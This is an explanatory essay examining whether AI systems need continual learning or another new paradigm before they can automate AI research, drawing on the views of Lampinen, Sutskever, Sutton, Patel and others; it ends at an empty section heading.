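# Do AI systems need a new paradigm, such as continual learning, before they can automate AI research?

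## What the claim says and how current models learn

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, build and test better AI systems. Leading developers are openly pursuing it, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an "automated AI researcher". The systems they plan to use are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code on request. Researchers disagree about whether the methods that produced these models are enough. Some think they are not, because the models lack an ability that human researchers have and that more training of the same kind would not give them. The ability they often name is continual learning, the capacity to keep improving from experience after training has ended. On this view, the field needs a paradigm shift, meaning a new learning algorithm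 or architecture, before AI can automate its own research.

Written out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Current AI systems lack some capability, such as continual learning.
2. Scaling the present recipe (more computing power, more data, more training of the kinds already in use) will not supply it.
3. No system can automate AI research without it.
4. Therefore a paradigm shift must come before AI can automate AI research.

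One can reject any of the three premises and still accept the other two. Against premise 1, many chat products already write notes about their users and read them back later, which is a kind of learning from experience. Against premise 2, there is evidence that scale has already reduced an obstacle once thought to need special algorithms. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that larger models with more training forget less when they learn something new. Against premise 3, Lampinen argues that even if a mathematician learns a new field more efficiently than a language model does, the model may still reach new insights in that field. This last point carries some weight because Lampinen thinks continual learning is very important.

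If all three premises are true, something other than scale must come before AI systems can automate AI research, but it could be a modest addition to current methods. Concluding that a paradigm shift is needed requires the further claim that no modest addition would be enough. The premises also don't show when the missing method will arrive, which could be next year or in thirty years. Nor do they show that people must find it unaided. AI systems without the missing capability might still run most of the experiments that lead to it, in which case the shift would come before full automation and partial automation would have helped produce it.

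### From training to use

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating.

The weights begin as random values. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), which is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches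 zero. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer. Predicting well across such varied text requires grammar, a great many facts and some ability to follow an argument.

After pre-training, developers usually put the model through other stages, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, before reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. Training then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, perhaps after many thousands of tokens, and gives little information about which steps led to success. Some methods therefore add a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going.

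After training, the model stops learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights stay fixed while people use the released model. The company may collect their feedback and train a new version on it, but that training happens separately from use. For large changes, the company may start over. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, is the record of an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers. It says the prevailing practice is to retrain from scratch as new data arrives, and calls this unsustainable.

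A frozen model can still adapt while someone is using it, through in-context learning. For example, if a user explains an invented card game and shows two sample hands, the model can often play a third. The explanation and sample hands sit in the context window, the stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once, and they influence every later prediction without changing the weights. When the session ends, its contents normally drop out of the context window, and the next session starts from the same weights. Lampinen gives the example of a researcher who writes a paper with a model's help and later wants to start a follow-up, but must first put the original paper back into the context.

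External memory partly makes up for this. An agent, which is a language model that can take many steps and use tools, can save notes or files and read them back into its context window in a later session. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the notes help only if the agent finds the right one and applies it properly. Without such memory, a model can repeat a mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections, as in Oxford AIGI's hypothetical example of a coding assistant.

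The classic obstacle to training a model continually while it is in use is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network can lose abilities it had before when it trains on something new. Frequent updates to a large model are also expensive, especially if every user needs a different version, and much of ordinary use gives no clear signal of what the model should have done. Researchers have proposed many remedies, such as replaying old examples during new training or changing only a small part of the weights.

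It is less clear than it once was how serious a problem forgetting is in large models. The standard pipeline already trains one network on several very different kinds of data in succession, and Lampinen observes that this could not work if each stage erased what the previous one had taught. Size is part of the explanation, because in wider networks the weight changes for different tasks overlap less and so interfere less. But the pipeline has only a handful of stages, which engineers plan and check. Learning on the job would mean a great many small updates from material nobody had selected, and the pipeline's success does not guarantee that this would work.

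### Continual learning, sample efficiency, generalization and world models

Critics mean different things by "some capability" in Premise 1. Four candidates come up repeatedly, and they are easy to confuse.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during deployment, without the loss of existing abilities. A new bank clerk who learns how the branch files its loans has learned continually if, three months later, they still know this and can still write a decent letter. Whether an agent is a continual learner is close to a yes-or-no matter, since it only has to undergo persistent updates while in use. Its effectiveness is a matter of degree and depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skill from the updates, and how well its older abilities survive them. A coding agent that keeps a file of lessons about a project meets the minimum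 condition and does modestly on the rest. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that current systems have no continual learning, so its defenders need the weaker and more plausible claim that current systems have too little.

Definitions of continual learning also differ on which part of the system has to change. Oxford AIGI counts only changes to the weights. That makes sense for its purpose, because a developer can delete a harmful document from an agent's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. The question of automating research calls for a wider definition that includes updates to notes, tools and the program that runs the model, because a lasting and useful lesson helps a research project wherever the system stores it. Whether notes can hold every lesson that matters is a separate empirical question.

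Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or trial. A child who has seen one giraffe will recognise the next. Sample efficiency is different from how often a learner updates. An assistant whose weights change after every conversation learns continually in the minimal sense, but if it needs a thousand corrections to drop one bad habit, it learns too slowly to be a useful colleague. By contrast, today's language models may learn a pattern from two examples within a session, but the pattern is gone by the next session.

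Generalization is good performance on tasks unlike those in training. For example, someone who learned to drive a small car on quiet roads can usually manage a van in the rain. A system might learn quickly from a few examples and still generalize badly if what it learned depends on their surface details.

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. A cook uses one when lowering the heat before the milk boils over. A system can have a perfect world model of a small domain and still lack the other abilities. A conventional chess program, for example, can predict exactly which position each move would produce because the rules are built into it. But it may play its hundredth game against the same opponent just as it played the first, and it cannot play draughts.

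The four affect one another. A learner with a good world model can simulate actions, so it needs fewer real trials and is more sample-efficient. Past learning can also speed up future learning. Lampinen notes that a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. Lampinen thinks the main weakness of current language models is in learning that builds on earlier learning, and that forgetting is the smaller problem. Preventing forgetting alone would therefore not satisfy a critic who shares this view.

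Telling them apart also requires careful measurement, because a strong model can do well on a job without having learned anything from it. *Continual Learning Bench* tests systems in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks within a field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only if it carries something over from one task to the next. The benchmark uses a gain measure to separate what a system learned along the way from what it could do at the start.

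### How large a change counts as a new paradigm

Premise 2 and the conclusion both depend on which changes go beyond the present recipe. The smallest change is to scale up the same procedures, with a larger network, more data, more computing power, and more RL on more tasks. A bigger change is to add a training stage or memory system while keeping the underlying network and its learning rule. The biggest is a new learning algorithm or architecture, which is the only change that amounts to a paradigm shift in the sense used above. Many of the disagreements about continual learning concern the second kind of change.

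Kanan and colleagues list combining in-context learning with occasional changes to the weights among the seminar's promising directions. An agent would adapt within its context window during the day's work. At intervals, a training process would distill the useful part of that context into the weights by training the model to make the same predictions without the context as it made with it. Learning in context avoids resource-intensive weight changes that risk forgetting, and the periodic transfer keeps the context from growing indefinitely.

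Lampinen leaves open whether such additions suffice. They may be enough, because if a system can write notes, retrieve them when needed and distil them into its weights, the main remaining obstacle may be expense, which falls as smaller models reach a given level of performance. But no context window holds unlimited notes, and no developer can distil every context. Lampinen raises another possibility, that efficient learning that builds on itself requires a change of architecture to remove the sharp boundary between what language models learn in context and what they learn in their weights. Brains have no such boundary. Connections between neurons change over periods that range from milliseconds to a lifetime, and the brain's different memory systems overlap in the timescales they cover.

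These distinctions resolve some apparent disagreements. A researcher who says that scale alone will not produce continual learning and another who says that no new paradigm is necessary may both expect a memory system and an extra training stage on top of a familiar network. Both could be right, in which case the first two premises of the argument are true but its conclusion is false.

### How much of the research AI would have to do

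"Automate", like "paradigm", can mean many things. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them.

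AI research can be automated to three degrees. AI can assist, as when it explains an error message, writes a function or carries out large parts of a task under a person's close direction. It can also lead work under supervision. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "leads" for level 4 on Epoch's scale. According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the company means that the model completes most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Finally, AI can work without human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, as Anthropic uses the scale, a level 5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Fully automating AI research means reaching this last degree across the whole cycle, from choosing questions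 to interpreting results.

Much of the dispute depends on how much automation people mean. If "automate" means "assist", premise 3 is false, because models with frozen weights assist researchers every day. If it means that AI leads the work under supervision, the premise is also doubtful. According to Mint, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and put none of it at level 5. Anthropic made this estimate itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence of this kind comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. But even a much lower figure would show that AI can lead some research tasks without strong continual learning. It is still unclear whether AI could do the whole job with nobody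 directing it.

Working without direction would also require research taste, the judgement to pick problems, ideas and experiments that are likely to lead to useful results. People currently supply most of it. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

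One published plan for self-improving AI places learning after deployment between these degrees of automation, after a good deal of automation but before the most complete kind. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the plan, which comes from a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions. In the first stage, an AI system only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. In later stages, it works out what new experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

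OpenAI's target is hard to place on such a scale. The company describes its planned researcher as working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI could meet the target in March 2028 with people still approving the questions and ready to overrule the answers. In that case, people who predicted that AI would lead AI research by then and people who predicted that it would not yet manage alone could both fairly claim to have been right.

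## The view that current methods lack a basic principle of learning

Ilya Sutskever is one of the most prominent researchers to argue that scaling up current models will not give them what they lack. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed how much neural networks could gain from more computing power, and later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In 2024 he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which set out to do research without the distraction of commercial products. He explained his view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

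Sutskever says the most fundamental weakness of models is that they generalize "dramatically worse than people". He also thinks continual learning is important. He believes that people learn by some principle that machine learning does not yet use, and that scaling up current methods will not supply it. His view supports the first two premises of the argument, that current systems lack something and that scale will not provide it.

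### From scaling back to research

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas. From about 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up one method, pre-training. OpenAI's model GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, had shown that pre-training improved predictably with scale. Companies liked this because they knew that buying more computers and data would give them a better model, while paying researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing. But everyone then worked on the same thing, and Sutskever says the field ended up with more companies than ideas. He now expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

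One reason is that pre-training will run out of text. Developers have responded by putting more computing power into RL, which can use a great deal of it because long attempts take a lot of computing power to generate and each teaches the model relatively little. Sutskever also doubts that scale alone would achieve enough even if companies could afford it. He says a hundredfold increase would certainly make models different, but he does not think it would transform everything. He gave no calculation or experiment to support this, so his doubt depends on whether he is right about what is wrong with the models.

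He also acknowledges that the line between scaling and research is blurred. The move from pre-training to RL already changed the training recipe. If someone finds another training method that makes better use of computing power, he thinks it will be unclear whether to call that scaling. A defender of scaling could therefore accept much of what he expects but call it scaling.

### How a model can pass hard tests and fail at simple work

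Sutskever starts by asking why models did so well on difficult tests when, as he saw it in late 2025, their economic effect lagged far behind. He gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and fixes it, but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model's next fix brings back the first bug, and it can keep alternating between the two.

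Sutskever suggested, half seriously, that RL may make models too narrowly focused to notice ordinary things. His other explanation concerns how companies choose what to train on. In pre-training, developers hardly have to choose, because they use all the text they can get. For RL, they must choose which of endless possible environments to build, each of which is a set of tasks with a procedure for scoring attempts. Sutskever thinks that teams often take their ideas, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which they want the next model to look good. This would do little harm if skill gained on test-like tasks carried over to ordinary work, but if models generalize badly, their scores rise much more than their ordinary work improves.

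Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and he agreed when Patel chose the second. He said models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

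The analogy shows that the same score is weaker evidence of general ability when more practice lies behind it. It gives no reason to think that the extra practice did any harm, because the student who excelled after 100 hours probably had more ability to begin with. Patel asked what in a model would correspond to whatever had prepared that student for those 100 hours. Sutskever replied only that some people have "it", and that he had known such a student as an undergraduate. The bug example is limited too, because one anecdote cannot show how common a failure is, and a later model might escape the loop without generalizing any better.

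Patel pointed out that developers could either keep adding environments for whatever is missing, such as good judgement about the design of a large program, or look for a way to make training in one environment improve performance in others. Someone who expects scale to be enough can accept Sutskever's whole account of the test scores and still favour adding environments, hoping that a wide enough range will cover nearly all kinds of work.

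Research itself may be hard to cover with scored tasks. Patel described how the junior researchers Sutskever mentors would learn by talking with him, reading his code and picking up how he thinks. Nobody has to set them a curriculum of automatically scored tasks. A model that could learn only from such tasks would need someone to write a procedure for scoring research judgement, which is much harder than checking whether a bug is fixed.

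### The argument from recently invented skills

A defender of current methods can reply that comparing people with models is unfair, because people have hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind them. Sutskever accepts this for some skills. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision, and he thinks that at age five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Sight and movement mattered to our ancestors for so long that evolution may have given us a strong prior, meaning starting assumptions or abilities that leave us less to learn.

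Mathematics and computer programming, by contrast, are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. Yet people learn both reliably and, in Sutskever's view, far more efficiently than models do. If built-in knowledge cannot explain this, he reasons, people probably have a better general way of learning. In his words, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He concludes that some principle would let machines learn as people do, and he takes the existence of people as proof that this is possible.

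The weak point of this argument is that evolution may have prepared people for mathematics and programming by shaping abilities that first served other purposes. Some of these could be very old, such as judging quantities, picturing objects in space and planning several steps ahead. Language is younger but still far older than algebra. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, so it is not surprising that people can learn them. If evolution did prepare people in this way, part of the human advantage would come from built-in abilities, and a model might acquire equivalents from enough varied data. Sutskever's wording leaves some room for this, since he says only that the advantage is "probably not so much a complicated prior".

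He himself raised another difficulty, which is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If they do, and the extra computing matters for learning, some of what looks like a better algorithm is really more powerful hardware. He sees this as a possible obstacle to building such a learner, though he thinks a missing principle exists either way. It could also count in favour of scale, because models would then be further behind the brain in computing power than they appear.

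Patel asked whether childhood might serve as pre-training, since a fifteen-year-old has spent years taking in the world before doing any paid work. Sutskever answered that by fifteen a person has seen only a tiny fraction of the data that a model has. Fifteen-year-olds know much less than models, he said, but they know it more deeply and do not make the mistakes that models make. The size of the gap in data depends partly on how one counts what a child sees and hears.

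Even if the whole argument is correct, it doesn't refute Lampinen's point that a less efficient learner may still reach new insights. As Patel remarked, models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, despite learning both so inefficiently. A company that wants to automate research might accept an inefficient learner for as long as the company could supply the data.

### What a value function can and cannot add

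Sutskever's clearest example of a possible improvement to current training is the value function, a running estimate of how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong and can learn from the mistake without finishing the game.

Suppose an agent without a value function spends 1,000 steps trying to prove a theorem. At step 200 it commits to a line of attack. At step 700 it finds a counterexample that rules this line out, but it carries on and submits a failed proof at step 1,000, which a grader scores 0. That score is the only signal, and training applies it to every step. If the agent usually does better, all 1,000 steps become slightly less likely, including the first 200, which may have been sensible. Training can separate the bad choice from the rest only by averaging over many attempts. Working out which steps deserve credit or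 blame is known as the credit assignment problem.

Now add a value function *V*, which gives the estimated chance of success at each point. Say that *V* stays at 0.5 until the agent finds the counterexample at step 700, when it drops to 0.1. A technique called temporal-difference learning uses changes in this estimate as its signal. At each step it computes

δ = *r* + *V*(next state) − *V*(current state),

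where *r* is any reward the agent receives at that step. Before the final grade, δ is −0.4 at step 700 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent can learn something 300 steps before the attempt ends. The drop also lowers *V* for the states just before step 700, because they have turned out to lead somewhere bad. Over repeated attempts the low estimate spreads backwards, until *V* falls as soon as the agent commits to that line of attack at step 200. The penalty then falls on the decision that caused the failure.

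Learning an accurate *V* can be difficult. Patel said the developers of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, were concerned that attempts can unfold in too many ways for a network to learn the value of each intermediate point. A model may also follow a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever thought learning *V* might be hard but saw no reason why neural networks could not do it.

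He thinks people have a very robust value function, which is how learner drivers can tell they are driving badly without a teacher. He suspects emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but who took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is thin evidence, because it is a single case told from memory and the damage may have affected more than emotion.

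Yet Sutskever does not think the value function is the missing principle. He told Patel that anything one can do with a value function, one can also do without it, just more slowly. Its absence is therefore little evidence that current methods face a barrier in principle, though slower learning could still matter a great deal in practice. If a research project takes three months and receives a single grade at the end, each running copy of an agent that learns only from grades has four grades a year to learn from.

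A model also has to learn its value function, so the function can generalize badly. One that works for proofs may be useless for judging a half-finished experiment. Researchers have to make a similar judgement when an experiment contradicts an idea. The idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and they have to decide whether to keep going. Sutskever describes his own research taste as relying on a conviction about how AI ought to work, which he draws partly from the brain and partly from a sense of simplicity and beauty.

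### Sutton's objection to learning from people

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the problem starts with pre-training. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that language models learn to mimic what a person would say in a given situation, when they ought to learn from their own experience. He wants an agent that acts, sees what happens and changes accordingly.

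Sutton argues that language models have no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. In his view they also have no ground truth, so there is no way to check during normal use whether they said the right thing. An agent with a reward has such a check, because the right action is the one that brings reward. So does an agent that predicts what will happen next and then observes whether it does. Without a check, he says, what a model learns from text cannot count as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and the model has no truth to guess at.

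Patel replied that models do make predictions, about the next token, and that training corrects them. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, that the model does not really predict how the world will respond, and that an unexpected response does not change it. Patel pointed out that models do adjust within a session, for example by abandoning one approach to a mathematics problem and trying another. They were partly talking about different things, since Sutton expects learning to change the weights and Patel was describing in-context learning.

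Many supporters of scaling appeal to Sutton's own 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues from some 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models seem to fit this pattern because they use enormous amounts of computing power to learn. Sutton agrees that they do, but points out that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge and are limited by the supply of text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses to a more general one.

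Patel asked why experience could not be added on top of a language model. Training on text lets the model make reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, so RL has successes to reward. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge does not have to fail, but said that in practice it always has, because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach and others overtake them. The game-playing program AlphaZero is evidence for his view, since it improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge. But board games have fixed rules, a clear winner and practice that takes very few resources. An agent that began with no knowledge of programming would hardly ever write a working AI experiment by chance, so it would have few successes to learn from. Sutton himself calls the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the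 next 70 years.

Sutton's objection also fits pre-training better than it fits RL. Patel noted that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and so appeared to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but replied that in mathematics one can compute the consequences of an assumption, while in the empirical world one has to learn them. AI research involves both, because a researcher can derive a formula on paper but usually has to run a new training method to see whether it works.

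Sutton's and Sutskever's views are closest on generalization. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data. Sutton says nothing in the method favours a solution that will also work well on other problems. When a network does generalize well, he credits the researchers who kept changing it until it did. He regards catastrophic forgetting as an example of bad generalization.

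Patel cited large models' progress from simple sums to Olympiad problems as evidence against this. Sutton replied that nobody knows what was in the models' training data, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it is not generalization. His caution is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, since he could discount almost any success by a large model on the same grounds.

Sutton and Sutskever disagree about what makes human intelligence special. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding people, with language as a thin layer on top. Sutskever's argument depends on mathematics and programming, which other mammals cannot learn. If people share their basic way of learning with other mammals, it cannot by itself explain why people are so good at algebra, and some of the explanation must lie in abilities that other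 mammals lack. That would weaken Sutskever's inference that people have a better general learning algorithm.

### What Sutskever has said and shown since

In the interview, Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The rapid progress of models since then therefore does not refute him. Stronger evidence against him would be a model that learned unfamiliar subjects from about as little data and instruction as people need, with no change to the underlying method.

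Sutskever expects a system that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He did not argue for the third premise, that no system can automate AI research without the missing capability, and his remarks offer it little direct support. When Patel suggested that such a learner could become superhuman at machine-learning research and so improve its own algorithm, Sutskever talked about economic growth. Asked about running many copies of himself, he expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently.

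He also declined to describe his own solution, telling Patel that he had many opinions about the missing principle but that people no longer discuss some machine-learning ideas freely. SSI exists to pursue these ideas, which gives him a financial interest in the claim that current methods are not enough. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist in putting the company's total reported funding at $8 billion.

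Much of that money came in July 2026 from the chip maker Nvidia, which announced that the investment and access to its new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". It also reported that Nvidia had seen the secret research and described significant milestones, but that SSI had released no notable models or papers. The investment suggests that some well-informed outsiders found the work promising, though Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips. Sutskever gave one hint about the work in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, saying that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

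In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported rumours that SSI was about to launch its first language model, and that the model could update its weights while reading a document. If true, this would be a direct attempt at continual learning. But the launch date came from one of SSI's investors and the description of the model came from unnamed experts, while Sutskever stayed silent. The report includes no measurements of whether such a model generalizes better.

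## The view that models must learn on the job to replace skilled workers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Sutskever and Sutton, has made his own case for continual learning. He starts from what makes people useful at work, rather than from how they learn, as Sutskever does. In June 2025, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them. He thought this was hard mainly because models do not get better with practice. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later defined roughly as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

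### Why a tool that never improves does not replace an employee

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build tools out of language models for his podcast. He wanted them to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online, and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks ought to suit a language model because they are short, self-contained, and involve only text. Patel rated the results five out of ten. He found that impressive, but he still hired a person to rewrite his transcripts.

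Patel was bothered that the rating stayed at five. He could reword the instructions, but he could not give a model general feedback, as he would an editor, and expect better work the following week. Suppose a new editor picks a good clip four times in ten at first, and eight times in ten after six months of seeing what the audience likes. A tool that stays at five in ten is better than the editor in the first weeks but much worse after six months, and somebody still has to check every clip it picks. Patel thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements as they go.

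Models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a whole paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The model lost this improvement when the session ended. Some coding agents try to keep what they have learned by summarizing a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

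Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student starts to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and Patel said that written summaries would be brittle "outside of software engineering", which consists mostly of text. Much of AI research is software engineering, so his argument applies less clearly to research than to podcast editing. It may still apply to research taste, which researchers find hard to write down.

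The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this depended on how people use the tools. If a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model his style, Patel could save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. A programmer could explain an optimization in a comment next to the code, where the agent would see it before changing anything, though Mowshowitz did not know whether this worked yet. He also thought Patel was overlooking the cost of training people, since many employees are not worth their pay for years. He added that hardly anyone had put a comparable effort into preparing a model for one particular job.

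Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

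Patel's evidence is one user's experience with mid-2025 models, and the replies give good reasons to think his tools could have scored above five. But in Mowshowitz's examples, a person has to notice what the model should remember and arrange for the model to remember it, whereas a good employee does this without being asked.

### How long Patel expected it to take

Patel would bet at even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He would take the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models, but he pointed out that seven years is a long time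 in AI, since OpenAI's first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier.

Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, gave continual learning even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research that would produce it.

In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that continual learning would arrive gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 to be powerful and which developers are still improving. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also thought rivals would soon figure out how any such feature worked and copy it, so the first company to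 have one would not get far ahead.

Other researchers expected a shorter wait. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told people to expect a major update to the algorithms behind language models, and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. His view is closer to Sutskever's than to that of people who think scale will be enough, because he expects the missing piece to come from new ideas. His estimate is hard to convert into a date, since important papers can appear months or years apart.

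### The dilemma about training models on office software

Patel's best-known argument, also in the December essay, is about how AI companies spend their money. A supply chain of firms builds RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel thinks this is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI is close. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he argues, there is no point in training them on each program beforehand, just as people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. If models won't soon learn this way, then AGI is not near.

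Patel illustrated this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this answer showed what is wrong with training a model for each task. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's job includes countless similar small tasks that change from day to day. Building a separate training procedure for each one wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a person can learn them from a brief explanation and some practice.

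*The data black hole at the center of AI* later added that training each skill into a model takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and scoring guides. In RL, the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would practise once or twice.

Models either will or will not soon learn on the job, so the dilemma covers every case. The problem is with the conclusions Patel draws from each possibility.

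Even if models will soon be able to learn on the job, training them on office software could still be worthwhile, because companies can sell the resulting product now and because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. The spending on this training is therefore weak evidence about whether companies expect such learning soon. Patel accepts the second reason for browsers and other common tools, but says that most jobs also require much knowledge specific to one company. He asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the industry builds so many RL environments. Mowshowitz's own answer to that question, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, was that RL clearly works and learning on the fly does not.

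The other half is the assumption that AGI must learn the way people do. A reader's comment on the December essay describes an alternative, in which a company is staffed by tens of thousands of copies of a model. When the copies notice that they are bad at a task, they build training environments for it, collect data from their own work and update the model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with so many copies working, they could collect it faster than a person learns the job. The commenter admits that this fails where practice is scarce, as in war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

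Patel describes a more general version of the same limitation. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks why models have improved so much more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. Part of his answer is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each get their own copy of a codebase, but they cannot all go through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would detect and block them, and building imitation websites takes a lot of labour.

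By this standard, AI research is a mixed case. Agents can attempt a small experiment thousands of times on identical copies of the code, but no company could repeat its largest training run a thousand times to see which decisions worked.

The dilemma is also in tension with Patel's own forecast. If continual learning arrives gradually, models may spend years able to learn on the job, but less well than people. During those years, it could make sense to train them on common software in advance and let them learn each workplace's habits on the job.

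### Patel's change of mind about AI research

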